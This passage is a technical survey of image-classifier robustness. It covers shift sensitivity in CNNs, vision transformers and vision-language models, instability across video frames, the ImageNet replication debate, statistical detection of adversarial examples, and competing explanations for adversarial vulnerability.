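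Training could in principle make up for the architecture's sensitivity to position, because it shows the network crops at many positions. According to Azulay and Weiss, however, the network learns to ignore position only for images that resemble the training set, and photographers don't frame their subjects at random. Nearly all the ImageNet photographs of Tibetan terriers, for example, are centred close-ups of the face. To test their claim, Azulay and Weiss scored each test image by its similarity to its ten nearest training images, using ResNet-50 features from just before the final layer. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the label of the most typical images, but the rate approached 30% for the least typical ones, even with ordinary crops. Networks with added blurring still changed up to 20% of labels on atypical images.

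### Transformers and vision-language models

Transformers have replaced convolutional networks in many vision systems. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers, and repeatedly combines information across patches. Shifting the image by one pixel moves pixels across the patch borders, so the contents of every patch change.

Michaeli and Soudry (2025), in *Alias-Free ViT*, measured how often shifting an image changes the label predicted by XCiT, a transformer that also contains some convolutional layers. They tested two sizes of the model using cyclic shifts, in which pixels that leave one side of the image reappear on the other. A random shift by a whole number of pixels changed the predicted label for 16.3% of ImageNet images with the smaller model and 8.6% with the larger one.

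They then measured how many images stay correctly classified under every shift of up to six pixels in each direction, which makes 169 positions. The smaller model's accuracy fell from 70.4% to 50.9%, and the larger one's from 82.0% to 70.9%. These are worst-case figures. For a camera that moves by chance, the random-shift rate is the relevant one. Wang and colleagues propose the average error over a stated distribution of perturbations as a separate measure for cases in which nobody chooses the perturbation. Their example is a medical scanner whose noise varies at random. A network that withstands every perturbation on 80% of scans but often errs on the others can be worse for patients than one that withstands 95% of random perturbations overall.

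Michaeli and Soudry also built a version of XCiT that suppresses aliasing throughout. Random shifts changed fewer than 1% of its labels, worst-case accuracy rose to 69.9% and 81.3%, and ordinary accuracy barely changed. So aliasing and related position effects cause most of the problem in these transformers too. The modified model took 487 hours to train instead of 69. It also did better with shifted crops, which imitate a moving camera and avoid the unnatural seam that cyclic shifts create.

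Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) ran a comparable test on vision-language models in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*. They shifted images left or right by 4, 8, 12 or 16 pixels, again cyclically, and checked whether the answer to a question about the image changed. The questions had short fixed answers such as "yes" or "B", so each answer works like a label. They turned off random sampling of the answers so that changes would come from the image and not from chance.

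The May 2024 version of GPT-4o changed its answer under at least one of the eight shifts for 19% of 560 images, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did so for 17%. Any single shift changed about 8% of GPT-4o's answers and 7% of Gemini's. Five open models, tested on the full set of 7,600 questions, changed answers for between 11% and 24% of images. All these models have since had successors, so the rates are weak evidence about the newest systems.

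The images came from NaturalBench, a collection of questions that look simple but that vision-language models often get wrong. This choice of collection did not appear to inflate the rate for the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, since the share of affected images was 17% on NaturalBench and between 17% and 25% on three other collections. Not all the changes were near-ties. In one example, the question was whether a picture shows two monarch butterflies, and a two-pixel shift turned "yes" into "no" with a large change in the answer's probability. Other harmless changes also affect predictions. In *PARC* (2025), changes in lighting were among the most damaging image variations for vision-language models.

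### Neighbouring frames of a video

Video provides near-identical pairs of images without artificial edits such as shifting a photograph. Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019) used video to build two test sets in *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?* From each video, they chose a random frame as the anchor and took the ten frames before it and the ten after it, roughly 0.3 seconds in each direction.

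Neighbouring frames can differ because an object leaves the picture or fast movement blurs it. Four trained reviewers therefore compared each neighbour with its anchor and rejected pairs with significant movement, blur or change of background. They also rejected pairs in which a distinctive feature, such as a dog's face, was visible in only one frame. They jointly checked every doubtful case and kept 81% of the roughly 71,660 pairs. The result was 3,139 anchors with a median of 20 similar frames each.

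Shankar and colleagues compared a classifier's accuracy on the anchors with its accuracy on the worst frame of each set, so a single misclassified neighbour made the whole set count as an error. Across more than 45 models, the median drop in accuracy was 16 percentage points on one test set and 10 on the other. On the first test set, an ordinary ResNet-50 fell from 67.5% to 52.5%. Further training on video frames raised its accuracy on the anchors to 80.8%, but it still dropped by 15.1 points. A model trained to resist gradient attacks dropped by 13.5 points, from a much lower 54.3%.

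The worst-frame rule gives a larger loss than a user would see on a random frame. If each of 20 neighbouring frames had an independent 1% chance of an error, 18% of the sets would contain at least one. An earlier video study by Gu and colleagues, which did not use the worst frame, found a loss of only about 3%. The two results are compatible because errors may be fairly rare on a given frame but still occur often in a system that classifies 30 frames a second.

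Real differences between frames account for only a small part of the loss. For the best model on the first test set, the loss was 16.2 points before human reviewers removed dissimilar pairs and 14.4 points afterwards.

### Rebuilding the ImageNet test set

Test accuracy is meant to predict accuracy on new inputs from the same source. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by making new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, following the original procedures as closely as they could.

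For ImageNet, they collected candidate photographs from Flickr, where the originals came from, and kept to uploads from a similar period. They then hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each worker saw a grid of 48 images with the name and definition of one class and selected the images that belonged to it. An image's selection frequency is the share of workers who select it. The grids also contained original ImageNet images, so the researchers could estimate selection frequencies for the old test set. For each class, they drew ten new images whose selection frequencies matched the old distribution, 10,000 in total.

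All the models did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model went from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet from 56.5% to 44.0%. The ranking of the models hardly changed, and for ImageNet a straight line fits the results well:

$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{old accuracy} - 20.2\%$$

To find the cause, Recht and colleagues split the difference in error rates into three parts. Let S be the old test set, S′ the new one, and D and D′ the distributions behind them. Then

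$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'})$$

where L is the error rate. The last bracket is the luck of the draw, and with 10,000 images it is about one point at most. The first bracket is overfitting to the old test set: researchers had compared models on it for years and may have chosen designs that suit its particular images. Later models went through more of this selection, so their gains should have shrunk on the new set. Instead, each extra point on the old set came with 1.1 points on the new one. That is strong evidence against the usual kind of overfitting, though it would not reveal a loss that is the same for every model. What remains is the middle bracket, a difference between the two distributions.

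Recht and colleagues drew two more test sets from the same pool of candidates and showed that a small change can produce such a difference.

| How they chose the new images | Average selection frequency | Change in average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the old test set | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Selection frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Highest selection frequency in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

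The researchers had reviewed all three sets by hand to remove wrong labels, but accuracy still varied by 14 points, depending only on how readily people had agreed that an image belonged to its class.

### Did the new images follow the old distribution?

The result for the matched set is puzzling because its images had an average selection frequency of 0.73, compared with 0.71 for the original images, so it should have been no harder than the original. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues replied in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) that the two sets only appeared to match, because about ten workers per image give only a rough estimate of its true selection frequency.

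They illustrate the problem with coin flips. Suppose one pile of coins always lands heads and another pile is fair. Someone flips every coin ten times and keeps only the fair coins that landed heads every time. Those coins have the same record as the rigged ones, but each has only an even chance of landing heads on the next flip. Similarly, the Flickr pool contained many images with a low true selection frequency, and some of them got a high score by luck. The original ImageNet images had already passed a selection, so a high score there more often reflected a high true selection frequency.

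Engstrom and colleagues work this out for a simple model. They assume that the true selection frequencies follow a bell-like curve with parameters α and β in the Flickr pool, and the same curve tilted upwards in ImageNet. After matching on n workers' votes, the new test set is a mixture, and ImageNet's own distribution makes up only this share of it:

$$\frac{n}{n + \alpha + \beta}$$

The rest follows the Flickr distribution. With α = β = 2, the share is 71% for ten workers and 91% for forty. More votes reduce the bias, but no finite number removes it.

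They then measured the selection frequencies again, using 40 workers per image and mixing old and new images in the same grids. The average was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones. Both were higher than before, which they attribute to better screening of the workers, but workers now selected the new images less often than the old ones.

Engstrom and colleagues estimated how much of the fall in accuracy this bias explains by reweighting the new images so that their selection frequencies had the same distribution as those of the old images. This reduced the fall from 11.7 points to 5.7. Correcting for noise in the new measurements reduced it further, to 4.6 points by one statistical method and to 3.6 points, give or take 1.5, by another. They also repeated the matching on the original votes with five per image instead of ten. Accuracy on the resulting set fell by 14 points instead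 of 12, as expected if noise in the votes causes the bias.

Recht and colleagues already suspected that the new images were slightly harder, and Engstrom and colleagues found a mechanism that would make them so, so the two papers disagree less than they may seem to. The rebuilt test set therefore shows that a small, unintended change in how people select photographs can lower accuracy by 12 points, not that classifiers lose that much on new images from the same distribution. People may not lose accuracy in the same way. In a separate check on CIFAR-10, Recht and colleagues found that human accuracy was about the same on the old and new images that were hardest for the models.

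### Three meanings of "indistinguishable"

Two individual images can look alike to a person or be close under a distance measure, but it makes little sense to call them statistically indistinguishable, because that term describes a relation between two collections of images.

An image can satisfy one of these descriptions and fail the others. Shifting a pattern of one-pixel-wide black and white stripes by one pixel turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black. This is the largest possible change by L2 and L-infinity distance, but a viewer would see the same fine grey texture. In the MNIST digits, the corner pixels are always black. If one corner pixel were brightened by a single step in every image, nobody would see the change and the distance would be tiny, but a test of that pixel could separate the altered images from the originals without error. Conversely, if somebody randomly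 splits a test set in half, no test should separate the halves, although the photographs are all different.

### Testing whether two batches differ

A two-sample test assumes that two batches come from the same distribution, measures how different they are, and calculates how often a difference at least that large would arise by chance. The permutation test does this by shuffling the data between the batches. If one batch is 1, 2, 3 and the other is 7, 8, 9, their averages differ by 6. There are 20 ways to divide these six numbers into two batches of three, and only the original division and its mirror image give a difference that large. The probability is therefore 2 in 20, or 10%, which is above the usual 5% threshold for rejecting the assumption. With four numbers in each batch, there are 70 divisions, and the same pattern would give 2 in 70, or about 3%. With one suspicious image and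 99 clean ones, there are 100 divisions, so the probability can be as low as 1%, but only if the suspicious image stands out more than every clean one.

Averages are too crude for images. A common replacement is the maximum mean discrepancy, which uses a function k that is large when two inputs are similar. For batches of m and n inputs, its square is

$$\frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i, x_j) + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} k(y_i, y_j) - \frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i, y_j)$$

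The first two terms are the average similarity within each batch, and the last subtracts twice the average similarity between the two batches. If the batches come from the same distribution, the result is close to zero.

Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, applied this test to batches of clean and adversarial inputs from datasets of MNIST digits, Android apps and medical measurements. They counted an attack as confidently detected only if the test rejected the assumption that the batches came from the same distribution in all 200 repetitions, each with newly drawn inputs. For most datasets and models, 50 adversarial examples were enough. Detecting an attack that changes only a few input values, but by a lot, required at least 100 examples when the target was a neural network. The test failed for MNIST examples made to fool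 decision trees, which classify inputs through a series of yes-or-no questions.

These adversarial inputs were therefore close to clean ones by distance, but in most cases batches of the two were easy to tell apart. This has limited use as a defence because, as the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) points out, the test needs 50 to 100 examples from each attack and class, and an attacker may send only one.

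The result also depends on the attack and the data. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, repeated the experiment with their own attack, which keeps the perturbation as small as it can. On CIFAR-10, the test could not separate the batches even when each contained 10,000 images. The distributions still differed, because anyone who knew the true labels could separate the batches by counting the attacked classifier's errors. The test looks only at the images and did not detect this difference.

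### Detecting one adversarial example

A useful defence has to judge inputs one at a time. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detecting adversarial inputs is closely linked to classifying them correctly, although detection looks easier because the system may reject a suspicious image without knowing what it shows.

A detector is robust at distance ε if it accepts and correctly labels the original image and, for every other image within ε of it, either gives the correct label or rejects the image. Such a detector can be used to build a classifier that never rejects an image and is robust at distance ε/2. Given an image z that an attacker has moved by at most ε/2 from the original, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 of z for one that the detector accepts, and returns the detector's label for that image.

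The search always succeeds, because the original image is within ε/2 of z and the detector accepts it. If the search finds a different image first, that image is also within ε/2 of z, so it is within ε of the original. Within that distance, the detector accepts only images that it labels correctly, so the label is still correct. A detector that is robust at 8/255 therefore implies a classifier that is robust at 4/255, with no additional training data.

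The theorem's classifier is impractical because it has to search too many images. If each of the 150,528 values in a colour image can stay the same, rise by one step or fall by one step, there are 3 to the power of 150,528 images to try. A fast detector could therefore exist even where a fast robust classifier does not. Tramèr uses the theorem to check published claims. He examined 14 proposed detectors and found that the results claimed for 12 of them would imply a classifier, however slow, far more robust than any known at the time. Such a classifier could exist, but a flaw in the evaluation is more likely. Proposed detectors have generally done well in their first tests and then failed against attacks designed to evade them, although work on statistical detection continues, as in *USAD* (2026).

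### Which meaning fits which experiment

| Inputs compared | Alike to a person | Close by L2 or L-infinity distance | Inseparable as batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs shifted by one pixel | Yes, in the researchers' own judgement | Often not | No test |
| Neighbouring video frames | Yes, in the reviewers' judgement | Not necessarily | No test |
| Old and rebuilt ImageNet test sets | No, the photographs differ | No | No, workers select the new images less often |
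| Clean and adversarial images | Usually for photographs, less so for digits | Yes, by design | Depends on the attack, the data and the test |

The video frames are the best evidence that classifiers assign different labels to images that people find alike, because reviewers checked the pairs and nobody edited the images. No experiment could show a similar effect between two collections whose images and true labels follow the same distribution, because a classifier fixed before the images were drawn has the same expected accuracy on both, and any gap is sampling error. A 12-point drop on 10,000 images is far too large to be sampling error, so unless the models had overfitted to the old test set, the drop is evidence that the two distributions differ.

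## Why misclassified inputs lie so close to correctly classified ones

An accurate classifier misclassifies few randomly drawn inputs, but a search finds a misclassified input close to almost any input. One of the MNIST networks that Szegedy and colleagues tested misclassified only 1.64% of the unaltered test digits, yet every training digit had a misclassified image close by. In this section, "close" means a small L2 distance unless otherwise stated.

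Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial inputs might be so improbable that a test set hardly ever contains one, and yet be dense, much like the rational numbers, or fractions. There is a fraction between any two numbers, however close, but the fractions have a total length of zero, so a number drawn at random between 0 and 1 has zero probability of being a fraction.

### Why the rational numbers are a poor comparison

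The comparison with fractions fails because class scores are continuous. If a wrong class scores higher than the true one at some input, the Lipschitz bound implies that it also scores higher at every input within some small distance. The error therefore fills a small ball, which has positive volume, whereas the fractions don't fill even the shortest interval. By the same bound, every correctly classified input with a positive margin has an error-free ball around it, so the errors cannot be dense either.

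These balls may be tiny, as the bounds for AlexNet were, and we can't infer from their positive volume how often photographs fall inside them. The question now is how a region that holds a very small share of all inputs can lie within a short distance of nearly all the others.

### Most of a high-dimensional sphere lies near every equator

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied a problem simple enough to analyse exactly. Each input has 500 coordinates, and the two classes are the surfaces of concentric spheres with radii 1 and 1.3. A rule that compares an input's distance from the centre with 1.15 makes no errors.

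The squares of a random point's 500 coordinates on the inner sphere add up to 1, so each square is 1/500 on average, and a typical coordinate is about 1/√500, or 0.045, in magnitude. If we call any direction north, the point's height above the equator is a single coordinate, so it is usually tiny. About 99% of the sphere's surface lies at heights between −0.115 and 0.115.

Suppose a classifier errs on 1% of the inner sphere, and all its errors sit in a cap around the north pole. On an ordinary globe of radius 1, the cap would start at a latitude of 78.5 degrees, 1.27 away from a point on the equator. In 500 dimensions, so little of the surface is near the pole that the cap must extend down to a height of 0.104 above the equator to contain 1% of the sphere. (The height of a random point roughly follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.045, and a bell curve exceeds 2.33 standard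 deviations 1% of the time; 2.33 × 0.045 is 0.104.) A typical point lies near the equator, so it is only about 0.10 from an error, while two random points on the sphere are about 1.41 apart.

Scattering the errors elsewhere doesn't help. By a theorem from the 1970s, a cap keeps the errors farther away, on average, than any other region of the same size. For an error rate μ in n dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is therefore at most about

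$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)$ is the number of standard deviations that a bell curve exceeds with probability μ. Nothing in the formula depends on the classifier. For 500 dimensions it gives these values:

| Error rate on the inner sphere | Largest possible average distance to an error |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.14 |
| 1 in a million | 0.21 |
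| 1 in a billion | 0.27 |

Cutting the error rate by a factor of 10,000, from one in a hundred to one in a million, only doubles the distance.

Gilmer and colleagues then trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units on 50 million points. It made no errors on 20 million new points. They then searched for errors with projected gradient descent, rescaling the point to its original length after every step so that its true class could not change. They found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere, while the closest two among 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. If the network's error rate on the inner sphere was one in ten million, then by the formula the average distance could have been at most 0.23, so the errors were not much closer than the geometry required.

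They also trained 60 networks of three kinds, the largest with eight layers and 29 million parameters, on different amounts of data. Whenever the error rate was high enough to measure, the average distance to an error was close to the limit. In spaces with fewer than 100 dimensions, the same attack found no errors, although that doesn't prove there were none.

For the spheres, even a small error rate puts an error near almost every point, and the errors can be moved much farther away only by making them far rarer. It is still an open question why the error rate isn't zero, given that a perfect rule exists.

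### Accurate, stable under noise and easy to attack

The spheres don't explain why large random changes are so much less harmful than small chosen ones. In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) built a model in which a classifier is accurate and withstands heavy noise but is still easy to attack. Each class's data fill a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions. The centres are 2ε apart, and the decision boundary is the flat surface halfway between them.

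Take ε = 0.05, so that the balls overlap almost completely. In two or three dimensions, the classifier would do little better than guessing. In 10,000 dimensions it hardly ever errs, because almost all the points in a ball lie close to the flat slice through its centre that runs parallel to the boundary. A point's distance from that slice is typically 0.01 or so, well short of the 0.05 that separates the slice from the boundary. If the data fill each ball evenly, the probability of an error is at most

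$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(1-\epsilon^2)^{n/2}$$

which is about two in a million here. It would be about 1% for 3,072 inputs, the size of a CIFAR-10 image.

The same concentration makes the points vulnerable. Nearly all of them are about 0.05 from the boundary, so a change of 0.1 straight towards it reverses the label of practically every one. A random change has much less effect because, as in the linear account, little of it is in the direction of the boundary. Even a random change of size 0.5, ten times what an attacker needs, typically moves the point only 0.5/√10,000, or 0.005, towards the boundary or away from it, which is a tenth of the distance to the boundary.

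Sutton and colleagues also give a bound for a single input at distance ε from a flat boundary. If random changes come evenly from a ball of radius δ around the input, the probability that one of them crosses the boundary is at most

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1-\frac{\epsilon^2}{\delta^2}\right)^{n/2}$$

Adding random noise of up to five times the distance to the decision boundary has about a 3 in 10²⁸ chance of causing a CIFAR-10 image to be misclassified. Misclassified inputs near the image occupy a positive volume because the classifier's outputs are continuous, but no realistic amount of random sampling would find them.

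To test this on real images, they split CIFAR-10 into 45 two-class problems and trained a convolutional network on each. They attacked every correctly classified image by moving it along the gradient and recorded the smallest step that changed the label. Then they tried 2,000 random changes on each image where the attack had worked. The table gives their results on test images. The CIFAR-10 column shows medians over pairs of classes that are next to each other in the dataset's list, and the ImageNet column is for a pretrained ResNet-50 with 1,000 classes.

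| Measurement | CIFAR-10 pairs | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95.80% | 70.8% |
| Attack changes the label | 89.96% | 94.2% |
| Any of 2,000 random changes up to 2 times as large does so | 0.17% | not measured |
| The same, up to 5 times as large | 2.57% | not measured |
| The same, up to 10 times as large | 40.57% | 2.5% |

The pattern agrees with the model, including the lower rate of random label changes for ImageNet, where each image has about 49 times as many input values. But the CIFAR-10 rate is much higher than a flat boundary would allow. For random changes ten times the attack's size, the bound allows about one success in ten million, so 2,000 attempts per image should change the label of at most one image in 5,000, whereas the measured rate was two in five. Either the boundary curves towards the images in many places, or measuring along a single gradient direction overestimated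 their distance from it. A true distance 30% below the measured one would account for most of the gap.

In the model, if each class fills half a ball and the flat faces touch, random changes reverse labels at a steady rate however many dimensions n there are. This is because the points' distance from the boundary, roughly 1/√n, shrinks at the same pace as the random movement towards it. If there is a fixed gap between the classes, the random movement becomes small relative to the gap as n grows, so it rarely reverses labels. Testing with noise can therefore miss the vulnerability even when the gap is small. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, adding noise during training lowered accuracy a lot and hardly reduced the share of images open to attack.

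### What the theorems assume about the data

Sutton and colleagues' explicit bounds require the data of each class to lie in a ball, with a density nowhere more than A times that of a uniform distribution over the ball. The bounds are proportional to A, so they are informative only if A is moderate.

For photographs, A is likely to be extremely large. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, so photographs vary a great deal in some directions and very little in others. If CIFAR-10 images filled their space evenly, but with only half as much range in half of the 3,072 directions as in the rest, the smallest ball around them would be mostly empty and A would be 2 to the power of 1,536, a number with 463 digits. With ε = 0.05, the bound on the error rate would be far above 1 and therefore uninformative. MNIST digits don't meet the condition for any A, because their corner pixels are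 always black.

A more general version of the theorems drops this condition and allows a gently curved boundary, but its bounds depend on how much of the data lies close to that boundary. Nobody has derived that amount for natural images, so the evidence that these images lie close to the boundary comes from Sutton and colleagues' measurements, not their theorems.

Gilmer and colleagues found that geometry does not force errors to be close to MNIST digits. They cut off a region containing 1% of the digits along a direction in which digits vary strongly, and treated that region as the errors of an imaginary classifier. The average distance from a digit to the region was 6.59, compared with only 1.3 for the errors of an ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7%. A second region, cut off along a direction in which digits hardly vary, contained 0.01% of the digits, and the average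 distance to it was 0.084. The direction a boundary faces therefore matters far more for digits than for spheres, where all directions are alike.

In high dimensions, a classifier can have a low error rate and still misclassify inputs that lie close to ones it classifies correctly. High-dimensional geometry does not make these errors unavoidable for images, so the position of the decision boundary must also depend on the data or the training.

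### Predictive patterns that people do not use

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues proposed that the cause lies in the data. They define a feature as any quantity computed from the input that helps to predict the label. Some features, such as the shape of an ear, survive small perturbations, but a small perturbation can make others, such as a faint texture, indicate the wrong label. Training rewards anything that predicts the label, so a classifier learns both kinds. On this account, an adversarial perturbation changes features that people ignore but that are real evidence for the class.

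They tested the idea with an experiment that gives a classifier nothing but apparently wrong labels:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10.
2. Take a training image, say of a dog, and choose another class, say "cat". Apply a small perturbation that makes the classifier label the image as a cat.
3. Store the perturbed image with the label "cat". Do the same for all the training images. To a person, the new dataset looks like ordinary photographs with wrong labels.
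4. Train a new classifier from scratch on this dataset alone.
5. Test the new classifier on unaltered photographs with their true labels.

The second network's accuracy on the test photographs was 63.3% when the new labels were random. If the perturbations were meaningless quirks of the first network, it would have been at the chance level of 10% or below. In a stricter version, every class had a fixed replacement, so all dogs got the same wrong label. A classifier that relied on the visible animal would be wrong on almost every test photograph, but the accuracy was 43.7%. The second network must have learned something from the perturbations that also held for real photographs.

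*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) lists this result among six findings that an explanation of adversarial examples should cover. But researchers dispute how to interpret the result, and the online journal Distill published several replies in the year it appeared.

In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace got a similar effect without perturbations. He took the training images that a briefly trained network had misclassified and labelled them with the network's wrong answers. A new network trained only on these images classified about half of the ordinary test images correctly. Wrong labels from a trained network evidently carry some of what it learned, so the relabelling experiment with perturbations may be a special case of copying one network into another. That weakens its result as evidence about adversarial examples in particular,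 but it doesn't refute the idea of non-robust features, because the first network's ordinary mistakes must also have had some basis in the images.

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh examined whether the perturbations had also altered features that people would recognise. He found some leakage in the version with random labels, but too little to explain the results, and the stricter version did not have the problem.

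Nakkiran's reply, *Adversarial Examples Are Just Bugs, Too*, is the most direct challenge. He constructed perturbations that fooled one network but hardly affected others, and repeated the relabelling experiment with them. This time the new network learned nothing that helped it classify ordinary photographs. So perturbations can carry real evidence about a class, but a network can also misclassify nearby inputs because of perturbations that carry none.

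### Too little data

Another possible explanation is that the training set is large enough to train an accurate classifier but too small to train a robust one. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018), Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues proved that this can happen even in a simple problem with two bell-shaped classes. One training example can be enough for high accuracy in that problem, but the number needed for robustness against small L-infinity changes grows roughly with the square root of the number of input dimensions.

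Suppose each example has 10,000 input values, each with a mean of 1 in class A and −1 in class B, plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 5. A learner takes a single example of class A and uses its values as the weights of a linear classifier with the boundary at zero, so each weight is 1 plus noise. New examples of class A score about 10,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so the classifier errs on roughly one in 20,000.

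An attacker who can change every input by e can lower the score by e times the sum of the absolute weights. The noise raises the average absolute weight from 1 to about 4.1, which makes the sum about 41,000. A change of e = 0.25, a twentieth of the noise's standard deviation, is then enough to reverse a typical label. If the learner averages 100 examples instead, the noise in each weight falls from 5 to 0.5, the average absolute weight is close to 1, and reversing a typical label takes a change of about 0.99. Noise in the weights mostly cancels out on new examples, but the attacker can choose the sign of each change so that every weight's noise helps lower the score.

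The spheres allow a test in which only the amount of data changes. Gilmer and colleagues built a network that squares its hidden values, so that its decision boundary is always an ellipsoid:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{500} \alpha_i z_i^2 = 1$$

Here the $z_i$ are the input's coordinates after a rotation, and the $\alpha_i$ depend on the network's parameters. The network classifies every possible input correctly exactly when every $\alpha_i$ is between 1/1.3² (about 0.59) and 1. With 50 million training points, all 500 of the $\alpha_i$ were in that range. With one million, most were outside it (the paper gives both 325 and 394 as the number), although the network still made no errors on 20 million random points.

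A typical input's squared components are nearly equal in all directions, so coefficients that are too large offset those that are too small, and only their average matters. An attacker can shift the input's length into the directions with large coefficients, where small ones no longer offset them. More training data eliminated this problem completely for this network. The ordinary network with two hidden layers was also trained on 50 million points, but it still had errors near correctly classified inputs.

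### The solutions that training prefers

Several classifiers can fit the same data equally well, and training determines which one results. Gilmer and colleagues started the squaring network from parameters that already classified both spheres perfectly, then trained it with the usual cross-entropy loss. The average loss kept falling, but adversarial examples appeared within 1,000 steps. Improvements on common inputs lowered the average loss more than errors on inputs that almost never occur raised it.

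Such solutions are easy to find. Gilmer and colleagues estimate that a classifier separating two concentric spheres in 2,000 dimensions can ignore 62% of the coordinates and still make practically no errors, so training for accuracy doesn't push it to use them. The classifier adds up the squares of the remaining 38% and compares the total with a threshold. For a typical point on the inner sphere, the total is 0.38, and moving the point by about 0.1 along the sphere can raise the total past the threshold, which causes a misclassification.

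The same data can be enough to build a robust classifier. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) uses a graph to classify points on the spheres. The graph links every two training points that are closer than a threshold slightly above √2, or about 1.41. Two random points on the inner sphere are almost always about 1.41 apart, so all the inner points are linked to one another. Two outer points are typically about 1.84 apart, and an outer and an inner point about 1.64, so the outer points have no links. Moving a test point slightly doesn't change this pattern, so its label stays the same. The method suits the spheres unusually well, and nothing similar works for photographs. But it shows that a lack of data cannot be the only reason ordinary networks fail on this problem.

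*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) proves that training a network with one hidden layer can lead to a vulnerable solution even when a robust network of the same kind fits the data. The theorem requires restrictive conditions on the training examples and doesn't cover the deep networks used for photographs.

### Features that share directions

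The most recent explanation concerns how networks store what they have learned. A layer with 512 units holds 512 numbers, so it has only 512 directions at right angles to one another. If a network gives each of thousands of features, such as "fur" or "wheel", its own direction, the directions must overlap, which is called superposition. This works well as long as few features are active at once. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) point out that superposition is common and give the example of ResNet-18, which computes scores for 1,000 ImageNet classes from only 512 numbers.

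Let $v_j$ be the direction of feature j, with length 1, and $a_j$ its strength. Reading feature j from the layer gives

$$a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(v_j \cdot v_i)$$

Interference from many other features can add up to a large change in the reading of a target feature. Suppose that 50 features each overlap with the target by 0.1, and that an attacker can change the strength of any feature by at most 0.1. Changing only the target moves its reading by 0.1. Changing the other 50 as well adds 50 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.5, for a total of 0.6. Aligned pixel changes add up similarly in the linear account, but here the small contributions come from features unrelated to the target. That would explain why adversarial perturbations often look like meaningless noise.

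Stevinson and colleagues tested this on an artificial task. Each input holds evidence for several classes, and the true label is the class with the most evidence, so they could recompute the label after every perturbation and count only real errors. The network has to pass the evidence through a layer with fewer dimensions than there are classes, which makes the classes' representations overlap. They used these overlaps to calculate the best possible perturbation and compared it with the ones that projected gradient descent found. The cosine similarity, which is 1 when two perturbations have the same direction, was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30, compared with 0 for random perturbations.

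The close match is unsurprising because the network is linear. The best perturbation is therefore the gradient of the difference between two class scores, and a gradient attack will almost certainly find something near it. The match confirms the calculation, but any linear classifier would pass the same kind of test, whether or not its features overlap. Stevinson and colleagues also report the predicted structure in attacks on vision transformers, most of which had a narrow layer inserted before the class scores. They describe superposition as sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability.

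Gorton and Lewis varied the amount of superposition directly. Their small networks compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. The task has no class labels, so they measured vulnerability by how much a small perturbation worsens the reconstruction. Such a network stores more features in overlapping directions when features are rarely active. Across 30 networks, vulnerability rose with superposition, apart from a dip where features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. They also found an effect in the other direction, with training on perturbed inputs reducing superposition. The average overlap in the ordinary network they examined was about twice that in its robust counterpart.

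The evidence from real image classifiers is indirect, because nobody can set the amount of superposition in them. Gorton and Lewis compared ResNet-18 models trained against attacks of different strengths. For each model, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to reconstruct a layer's values from a few active features at a time. The reconstructions were better for more robust models, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign that those models have less superposition. In another test, images altered by projected gradient descent activated 2.8 times as many of these features in the last stage as clean images did.

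But these results also fit the account of Ilyas and colleagues. Training on adversarial examples may teach a network to drop fragile features. Superposition would then fall because the network has fewer features to store, but the network would be more robust because the fragile features are gone, not because the remaining ones overlap less. Distinguishing the two explanations would require an experiment that changes the overlap in an image classifier while keeping its features the same.

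### Which accounts fit together

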